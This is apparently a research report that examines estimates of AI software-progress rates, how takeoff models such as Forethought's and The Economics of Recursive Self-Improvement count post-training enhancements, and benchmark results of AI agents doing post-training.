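The yearly rate also depends on the starting point. If few-shot prompting counts as part of the progress, the total in May 2020 starts at 1 instead of 26, and the rate in the middle row becomes 23 a year.

The write-up also has some inconsistencies. The total for data jumps from 30 to 134 when self-generated coding data is added, although that data has a composability of 0 and so should not change the total. Without that jump, the yearly factor would be about 7 (this report's arithmetic). The write-up also limits enhancements to 100 times the original inference compute, but includes a verifier that uses 200 times as much and LATS, which uses about 160 times as much.

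Lifland and colleagues published this estimate as unfinished work to get feedback. They were probably right to call the data insufficient, since plausibly changing a single guess moves the result from 4 to 29. The estimate also covers only the period before reasoning training.

A year later, Lifland listed the result as roughly tenfold a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) and recommended taking it "very lightly". The only other direct figure seems to be in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic put post-training progress at threefold a year in the policy, called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

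### Estimates from base models

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only base models. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. Giving a model a calculator or a better scaffold does not affect this measure.

They took the scaling law from the first section of this report and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date. For example, effective data is

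D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and β′ is the rate at which models get more out of the same amount of data. Effective parameters have a similar formula. Fitting both rates together gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4 (this report's arithmetic). The rounder figure of eight months gives 2.8.

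The model assumes that every developer has equally good software on any given date, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments to estimate a broadly similar rate, about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. It also leaves out post-training. But most of the gain it found came from training ever larger Transformers, as the previous section explained, so the similar rates don't mean that researchers found new methods at that pace.

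### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores usually come from finished models, after fine-tuning and sometimes reasoning training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They modelled each score as

Score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply its scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Since many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can place easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

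They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation share the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

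The main weakness is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two generations of Llama give rates of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Other methods in the same paper give central estimates of 2.7, 3.5, 10 and 20.

The 179 models include reasoning models, and the capability scale doesn't adjust for their extra inference compute. It scores o1 (high effort) at 2.28 and GPT-4o at 1.77. If the two had the same pretraining, that gap is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 21 with k at 0.168, or by 13 with the k from Llama 2 (this report's arithmetic). This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of about ten for reasoning training.

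It is less clear how much of that gain the yearly rate includes. A model can count towards the rate only if researchers have an estimate of its training compute, and companies publish little about post-training compute. The dataset also leaves out scaffolds built for one benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI therefore describes the result as mostly about pretraining, with some gains from post-training.

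MIRI's figure of 16 to 60 times a year instead measures how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. It is based on estimates of training compute and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the index, such as 30 or 35 points, the researcher found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives a yearly rate for that level. The median across levels was 16 and a weighted average was 57, which the researcher rounded to 60.

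Most of the lines have fewer than eight models, and the rates range from 2 to about 30,000. The steepest line, for 45 points, starts with Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, too soon for methods to have improved that much. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that took a lot of compute, lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

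The method uses reasoning models at their highest effort and doesn't count the extra inference compute. One of the post's examples compares Qwen2.5-72B with a Qwen3 reasoning model released 7.5 months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but its long answers made it more expensive to run. The base versions of the two models performed about equally. This suggests that the saving in training compute came from better pretraining or data, and that reasoning training provided the further improvement.

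Other estimates mix several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI lists a yearly rate of 3, with a range of 2 to 40, for *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), and says the rate includes some post-training gains. Lifland's own estimate in 2025 was 6.3. He started from about 4 and raised it because some methods help more at larger scales. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10, including post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page runs to September 2026, but none of its later titles is about the yearly rate.

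| Estimate | Yearly factor | Are enhancements included? |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 (1.8 to 6.4) | No |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 (2 to 40) | Some |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Some, but few specialized scaffolds |
| Lifland, 2025 | 6.3 | Some |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | Yes |
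| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 | Yes, along with distillation |

### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose that each year pretraining becomes three times as efficient and enhancements add another factor of two. If the gains multiply, an estimate from base models would give 3 and one from the benchmark scores of finished models would give 6. A forecaster can multiply the 3 by 2 to include enhancements, but multiplying the 6 by 2 would count them twice and give 12. The forecaster would then predict a 1,728-fold improvement over three years instead of a 216-fold one.

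The error could be larger with published figures. Spreading the tenfold gain from reasoning training over two years gives a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplying this by the benchmark-based rate of 6 gives 19 a year, or about 6,800-fold over three years (this report's arithmetic). Part of the increase from 6 to 19 might be justified, because the benchmark-based rate may not include the whole reasoning gain. But only the missing part should be added, and nobody knows how large it is.

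Lifland applied this rule in his 2025 notes, writing that forecasters should add post-training enhancements only "to the extent they aren't in other estimates". He didn't multiply his 6.3 by the tenfold trend from the SaferAI write-up. Ho's best guess of 10 already covers post-training, so under the same rule forecasters shouldn't add the enhancements to it again.

Software and hardware gains can overlap in a similar way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company whose chip utilization drops from 60% to 40% because it buys more chips. Its engineers then raise utilization back to 60%. This is a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but a forecaster who assumes that the new chips run at 60% utilization has already counted it as growth in compute.

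### Why subtraction doesn't isolate the enhancements

Dividing a benchmark-based rate by the base-model rate doesn't necessarily give the contribution of the enhancements. Dividing 6 by 2.8 gives about 2.1 a year, and the same calculation with MIRI's range gives 6 to 21 (this report's arithmetic).

Even the first figure is consistent with no contribution from enhancements, because it falls slightly below 1 if the base-model rate is at the upper end of its interval, 6.4. At the lower end, it is about 3.4. The base-model data also run from 2012 to 2023, while MIRI's start in 2023, so a change in the pace of pretraining progress would look like a contribution from enhancements.

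Better pretraining data is another part of the difference. Developers have moved their training data towards what people want models to do, such as mathematics and coding. This can raise benchmark scores much more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text, even if post-training stays the same. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, suggests that Llama 2 would probably beat the newer Qwen3 at the untested skill of recalling obscure forum posts from 2008.

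*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to explain how nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the training cost. It attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. The essay presents this breakdown as a plausible story rather than a measurement. If the breakdown is right, the largest factor was better data, which came from a carefully selected collection of educational web pages used in pretraining.

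Distillation affects the estimates differently. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain if we ignore the compute used to train BERT. MIRI includes distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them makes sense for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but less sense for predicting how capable the best model will be, since it has no better model to learn from.

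The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, although developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. Including the known ones lowers the rate slightly, from 6 to 5. The two results also estimate k from different sets of models, so we can't conclude that distillation has little effect.

Some of the apparent progress may not reflect gains in general ability. Newer models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in training, and their developers may have trained them for the kinds of task in current benchmarks. MIRI notes that the Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to recent tests and to agentic tasks, which hardly anyone was training models to do two years earlier. An old model may therefore need an unrealistic amount of extra compute to match a new one on this index.

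The difficulty may also vary by subject. Lifland compared Qwen models and found that the compute needed for a given score fell more than 10-fold a year in mathematics and coding, but 3- to 10-fold on two broader tests of knowledge and science. Reasoning training could explain the difference, since it helps most with mathematics and code, but so could better data or training aimed at those benchmarks.

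Lifland and colleagues describe comparing actual progress with the progress that models would have made if the enhancements had stayed fixed, which would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take the leading base model from each year and test it twice on the same new questions, once with a fixed set of 2023 enhancements and once with the best ones of its own year. They could then convert each year's difference into training compute. The growth in that figure from one year to the next would be the rate needed for takeoff models. The test would require access to base models that the leading companies rarely release.

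## How do takeoff models count the enhancements?

Takeoff models treat post-training enhancements in different ways. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds them to both the recent speed of software progress and r, the returns to software research. Adding them to the speed barely changes the model's main result, but without the addition to r, the median estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.83, and progress would probably slow down after the initial jump instead of accelerating.

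### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

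Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If the pattern continued, software would become infinitely good after eight months, so physical limits would have to stop it.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Since the number of researchers doubles each time, progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles is called r. It is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second (this report's arithmetic).

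Davidson and Houlden turn this into a model of what happens once AI does all the research on AI software. In their scenario, 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher at an AI company. The model has three equations:

Rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

- S is the level of AI software.
- L is the research labour of the AI systems. It is proportional to S, because better software gets more research out of the same chips.
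- C is the compute available for experiments, which the model holds constant.
- R is the total research input, and α is the weight of labour in it.
- λ reflects the fact that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If it is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the pace of progress.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
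- a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting speed.

If we put the second and third equations into the first and divide by S, we get the growth rate of software:

Growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Software growth therefore speeds up if r, defined as λα/β, is greater than 1. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before (this report's arithmetic). To stop software from becoming infinite, the model lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at an assumed limit.

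Software "doubles" when improvements to it help as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. These improvements include better algorithms, data, fine-tuning, scaffolds and the inference-time techniques behind o1. By this definition, an enhancement should count for less if it needs more inference compute, as in the fixed-budget accounting described earlier. But Forethought takes most of its numbers from studies of training efficiency and doesn't separate gains in capability from gains that come from more inference.

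### The adjustment to the doubling time

The model requires an estimate of how fast software was improving before AI took over the research. Forethought starts from the estimate that the training efficiency of base models doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shortens the doubling time to 6 months to account for post-training enhancements.

Doubling every 8 or 9 months is a 2.8-fold or 2.5-fold improvement a year, and doubling every 6 months is a fourfold improvement. The enhancements therefore add a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 a year (this report's arithmetic), much less than the two direct figures in the previous section, Anthropic's informal threefold and the SaferAI write-up's tenfold.

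Forethought then halves the doubling time from 6 months to 3, only because it changes the unit from training efficiency to parallel copies. Doubling training efficiency lets a company build a more capable model, which is worth more than having twice as many copies of the old one. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2. Attributing the whole change from 8 or 9 months to 3 to the enhancements would therefore overstate their effect, putting it at a factor of about 6 a year.

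The 6-month figure comes from Eth and Davidson's report, and it isn't a measurement of enhancements either. They had two estimates for language models. The first was the doubling time of about 8 months for training, which they considered too slow because it leaves out the enhancements. The second, from an informal analysis of prices, was that the number of tokens a dollar buys at equal model performance had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021.

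Forethought rounded this to 4 months and considered it too fast, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits. It averaged the two doubling times, 4 and 8 months, and used 6 months for the efficiency of both training and running models. The factor of 1.4 to 1.6 therefore depends on what companies charged for running their models. Averaging the two growth rates instead would have given 5.3 months and a factor of about 1.7 (this report's arithmetic).

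Eth and Davidson also cited the gains in the 2023 survey but didn't use them in the calculation. They added that the 6-month figure still excludes some enhancements.

### The adjustment to r

Forethought bases its estimate of r on Epoch AI's research on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought doubles this to 2.8, for the same reason that it halved the doubling time, and then multiplies by 1.45 for post-training enhancements, which gives about 4.

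It gives no calculation for the 1.45. It argues that fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts improve capabilities and can let models think faster, but may have strongly diminishing returns if the base model stays the same. Eth and Davidson had suggested that enhancements and faster thinking might together raise r by up to a factor of 2, assuming that their gains multiply with those from better training algorithms.

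The adjustments to r and to the doubling time are at least consistent with each other. If the enhancements shorten the doubling time from 8 or 9 months to 6 while research effort grows at the same pace, r should rise by a factor of 1.33 to 1.5 (this report's arithmetic). The 1.45 adjustment is within that range. Using both doesn't count the enhancements twice, because the doubling time sets the starting speed and r determines how that speed changes.

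Forethought then reduces r three times. It first lowers r from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows in this scenario. The second reduction is for the fixed scale of the hardware, which means researchers can't keep finding easy improvements that only work at a new scale. To allow for this, Forethought compares two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI's estimate, which holds performance fixed, is a doubling time of 16 months, and Epoch AI's is 9 months, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16.

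The last reduction accounts for the easy improvements that researchers will have used up before AI takes over their work. If software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits, r loses a tenth of its value with each tenfold improvement. Forethought assumes about three such improvements by 2030.

The last column of this table, calculated for this report, leaves out the factor of 1.45 and keeps the later steps in proportion.

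| Step | Published r | r without enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities counted as extra copies | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Post-training enhancements | 4 | 2.8 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | 2.1 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Easy improvements already used up | 1.2 | 0.83 |

### How much the result depends on the enhancements

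Forethought draws r from a range that extends a factor of 3 either side of the median of 1.2, from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal ratios. With the same spread around a median of m, the chance that r is above 1, which means progress accelerates, is ln(3m)/ln 9. This gives 58% for a median of 1.2 and 41% for 0.83, the median without the enhancements (this report's arithmetic). Leaving out the enhancements changes acceleration from somewhat likely to somewhat unlikely.

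If pretraining efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year and enhancements add a factor of E a year, total software growth rises by a factor of 1 + ln(E)/ln(2.8). If research effort stays the same, r rises by that factor too. The next table, also calculated for this report, applies this to several values of E.

| Yearly factor from enhancements | Multiplier on r | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
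| 1 (left out) | 1 | 0.83 | 41% |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 54% |
| 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 95% |

The median reaches 1 when the enhancements add only about 1.24 a year. With Anthropic's figure, the chance of acceleration would be about three in four, and with the SaferAI estimate, acceleration would be almost certain. Neither figure is reliable, so these rows mainly show how much the forecast depends on a rate that nobody has measured well.

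The calculation also applies the later reductions equally to all software, though they probably affect some kinds more than others. Forethought notes that a shortage of experiment compute is much less of a problem for enhancements than for pretraining. Without the enhancements, the reduction for fixed experiment compute should therefore be larger, and 0.83 may be too high.

The 9/16 reduction, however, comes from training image classifiers, and it's unclear whether it should apply to prompts and scaffolds. If it applied only to the pretraining part of r, the median with enhancements would be about 1.5 instead of 1.2 (this report's arithmetic).

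In a variant of the model, AI takes over the research gradually, so the simulation begins earlier and Forethought skips the last reduction. This gives a median r of 1.7. Leaving out the enhancements lowers the median to about 1.2 and the chance that r exceeds 1 from 74% to 57% (this report's arithmetic), so acceleration is still more likely than not, at least at the start.

An appendix estimates r without any gains in capability, counting only improvements that let the same chips run more copies of a model. It starts from 1.4 again and reduces this to about 1, because making training four times as efficient makes a model only two to four times as efficient to run. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, caching, storing parameters at lower precision, removing unneeded ones and sending easy tasks to smaller models. A rate based on compute-equivalent gains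 would miss several of these improvements, such as caching.

Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even on this narrow measure. But the appendix leaves out the three reductions that lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same reductions would turn a range of 1–2 into about 0.3–0.6 (this report's arithmetic). The case for acceleration therefore seems to depend on gains in capability, including those from post-training.

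### Why the doubling time matters less

Forethought's main estimate is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of overall AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

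Because of this unit, the doubling time largely cancels out. If r stays at exactly 1 and automation makes software progress eight times as fast (Forethought's median estimate), then after one year the company has made eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. This is true whether software used to double every 3 months or every 9. The doubling time only changes how many doublings the eight years contain, which is 32 in the first case and about 11 in the second.

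If r isn't 1, the doubling time has some effect because each doubling changes the speed a little. To see how much, this report ran the model with Forethought's median values, keeping the distance to the limits at 11 years of overall progress. Without enhancements, the doubling time would be about 4 months, half of the 8 months for base models.

| Recent doubling time | Starting r | Years of overall progress in the first year |
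|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 months | 0.83 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 0.83 | 2.4 |

Removing the enhancements from the doubling time alone changes almost nothing. Removing them from r halves the progress to less than three years' worth. The company still makes more than two years of progress in one year, because the initial eightfold speed-up comes from replacing human researchers and doesn't require r to be above 1.

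*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different model. It defines a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound if the number is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements compound.

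Forecasters still need to know the past rate of software progress, because their estimates of r depend on it. A year of progress at recent rates is also a larger improvement if the recent rate was higher. In the first two rows of the table, the company makes the same number of years of progress, but software doubles about 35 times with the shorter doubling time and about 26 times with the longer one.

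### A rate from base models and a score from finished ones

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors take a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, while people still do much of the research. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is similar to r before Forethought converts it into parallel copies.
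- The second quantity is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It sets the third quantity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index (this report's arithmetic). For the first, it uses the base-model estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. It assumes that research effort also triples, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return to research is therefore 1.

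Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To roughly estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and his co-authors compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. The authors think this estimate is very likely too high, and even 9% is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect seems to be growing.

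This calibration leaves the enhancements out of the software rate but includes them in the measure of capability, because the index uses the scores of finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two estimates for the "entire stack", 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, but doesn't use them in its calculation. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how using them would change the result. It also includes the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold.

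| Yearly software rate | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 6 | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5-fold |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

At a rate of 10, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough, and it would reverse the paper's conclusion. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would fall short at every rate in the table.

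Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper keeps the older figure for effort because its software rate is also from 2024. Updating only the software rate would overestimate the return to research. If software and research effort both grew tenfold a year, the return would be 1 again.

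Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They are least certain about the part of the model that covers how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress. Even so, they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also gives a much lower result than Forethought's. With a gain of 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.6, or 1.2 with a software rate of 10 (this report's arithmetic). Forethought's comparable figure, before it adds enhancements and makes its reductions, is 2.8. The results differ mainly because they describe different stages of automation. Forethought assumes that AI does all the research, so any improvement in AI goes fully into research labour.

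### If AI improves enhancements faster than pretraining

Forethought's single S can't show what happens if AI is better at improving one kind of software than another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* covers this case in a version of its model that divides algorithmic efficiency into two parts, A₁ and A₂, and lets AI speed up only A₂.

The authors expect AI to help most where it can check results with few resources. Their examples are making inference more efficient and improving elicitation (drawing out abilities a model already has, as prompts and scaffolds do). New architectures are harder to test, so AI might improve some post-training enhancements well before it makes much difference to the design of base models.

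What happens next depends on how the two parts combine. If they multiply, improving A₂ alone can keep raising total efficiency. But if both processes are necessary and their compute costs add up, total efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start at 2, so A is 1. Raising A₂ to 20 brings A to about 1.8, and further improvement in A₂ can't bring it above 2 (this report's example). Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI also began to improve the first part. The paper calls this a growth spurt.

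A spurt could also end because the improving part has a low ceiling, as engineering improvements for a particular chip do. A forecaster who estimated r from software progress during such a spurt would expect the acceleration to last longer than it could.

### How the models compare

| Model | Recent software rate | Treatment of enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Doubles every 6 months | Partly inside the rate; may also raise r, by up to a factor of 2 together with faster thinking |
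| Forethought, August 2025 | Doubles every 6 months, or every 3 months in parallel copies | Inside the rate, and raise r by a factor of 1.45 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Triples every year | Left out of the rate, but included in the benchmark scores that measure capability |
| AI 2027 takeoff supplement | Less central to the method | Largely absorbed by estimates of how long human researchers would need |

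The last row describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to Forethought, the forecast relies less on the returns to software research and more on how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. This kind of estimate should already include the enhancements, since the researchers could use better scaffolds and fine-tuning as well as better pretraining. Adding a separate yearly rate for enhancements would then count them twice.

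The forecast still depends on estimates of how much AI would speed up that work: 5 times for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417 times for one that surpasses the best human researchers. These multipliers help explain why it predicts faster progress than Forethought's model, which gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the supplement's median scenario.

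A forecast that extrapolated METR's time horizons would also include the effect of the enhancements, because METR tests finished models inside scaffolds. The forecaster would not need a separate figure for them as long as the mix of compute and software progress stayed similar. But predicting what happens when compute stops growing and software keeps improving would require separating the two, and therefore knowing the missing rate.

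The enhancements also matter less in models where compute keeps growing. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes hardware research and rising spending on chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a version in which more capable AI earns money to buy more compute and data. In these models, progress can accelerate even if r for software alone is below 1, so an error in the rate for enhancements is less likely to change the outcome.

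## Should takeoff models count the enhancements in their software-progress rate?

Takeoff models should count post-training enhancements, because a company that automated its research would use finished AI systems instead of base models. But there is little evidence that enhancements can keep improving at their past rate, so including them in a single rate that continues indefinitely is risky. A separate term with a limit would represent them better.

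### The case for counting them

The argument has three premises:

1. The feedback loop depends on how good the whole AI system is at research, including its tools, scaffold and fine-tuning.
2. Estimates from base models leave out part of the improvement in that system.
3. Enhancements need no new pretraining run and often little compute for experiments, so automated researchers could improve them faster than other software.

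If takeoff depends on the capabilities of the whole AI system, and base-model estimates leave out gains from post-training enhancements, a software-progress rate based on those estimates is too low. If enhancements are also the easiest software for AI to improve, the rate omits the part of software progress most likely to speed up.

The whole system clearly matters. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a scaffold for AI agents that fine-tune small language models. Using GLM-5.2, the agents averaged 39.0% in this scaffold and 31.7% in Claude Code. The scaffold made the automated researcher better at improving other models without changing the researcher's own parameters.

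Rates based on finished models already include some of the enhancements, so whether a particular rate leaves them out depends on its source. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone. It then includes Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain from enhancements, which brings the total to more than 30-fold a year by this report's arithmetic. It also warns that the historical record is short, since nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023.

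The claim that AI could improve enhancements fastest is less certain. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4, then lower it to 0.5 to 2 because their scenario holds computing hardware fixed. They expect the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and the higher end if prompts and scaffolds "can go a long way". Whether r stays above 1 could therefore depend on enhancements.

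Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but Eth and Davidson did too, so it isn't entirely independent support for their argument.

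### How much would retraining slow progress?

Pretraining a leading model takes about three months. If every software improvement had to wait for a new pretraining run, the wait could limit the speed of the feedback loop. Davidson examines this problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

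He first assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Each doubling of the pace then takes six software doublings instead of five, or about 20% more software progress. In an extreme scenario where one software doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

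This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson also considered a more sudden case, where AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. He modeled this case in two spreadsheets. One splits the compute equally between software research and continual retraining. The other applies each improvement immediately, which he thinks suits better prompts and tools, faster inference, and perhaps fine-tuning.

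The table shows how many months each model takes to reach infinite software, although real progress would hit some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter, or enhancements and faster inference bring large gains. He didn't model those gains. The spreadsheet without retraining comes closest to doing so, but it assumes developers can keep improving the same base model forever.

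Forethought's later takeoff model suggests that retraining matters less. It puts the chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one at 57% with the requirement to retrain and 56% without it. The two estimates are close because retraining has opposite effects in different simulations. It slows the acceleration when r is above 1, but when r is below 1 the company can let training runs get longer again, which softens the slowdown.

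Enhancements can be added without retraining, but this is a strong reason to model them separately only if automation arrives suddenly or progress accelerates very quickly. Otherwise, the case for counting them depends more on how much they improve the system and how little compute they take to develop.

### What automated researchers improve so far

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent could search the web, choose its training data and use any method, as long as it didn't train on the test questions or substitute another model. The full test has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks.

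In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's programming ability. Its first attempt used about 203,000 training examples and ran out of time. Claude then switched to 20,000 examples and later 30,000, fixed a missing file, and raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%. Inference for Claude itself cost $4.62.

The next table compares the original study's best agent with the TrainExplorer scaffold and with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the base models.

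| Benchmark | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
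| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

These results support the idea that AI can improve post-training quickly. With the same base models and GPU time, the average rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for TrainExplorer. The earlier agents therefore hadn't exhausted what post-training could do for these models.

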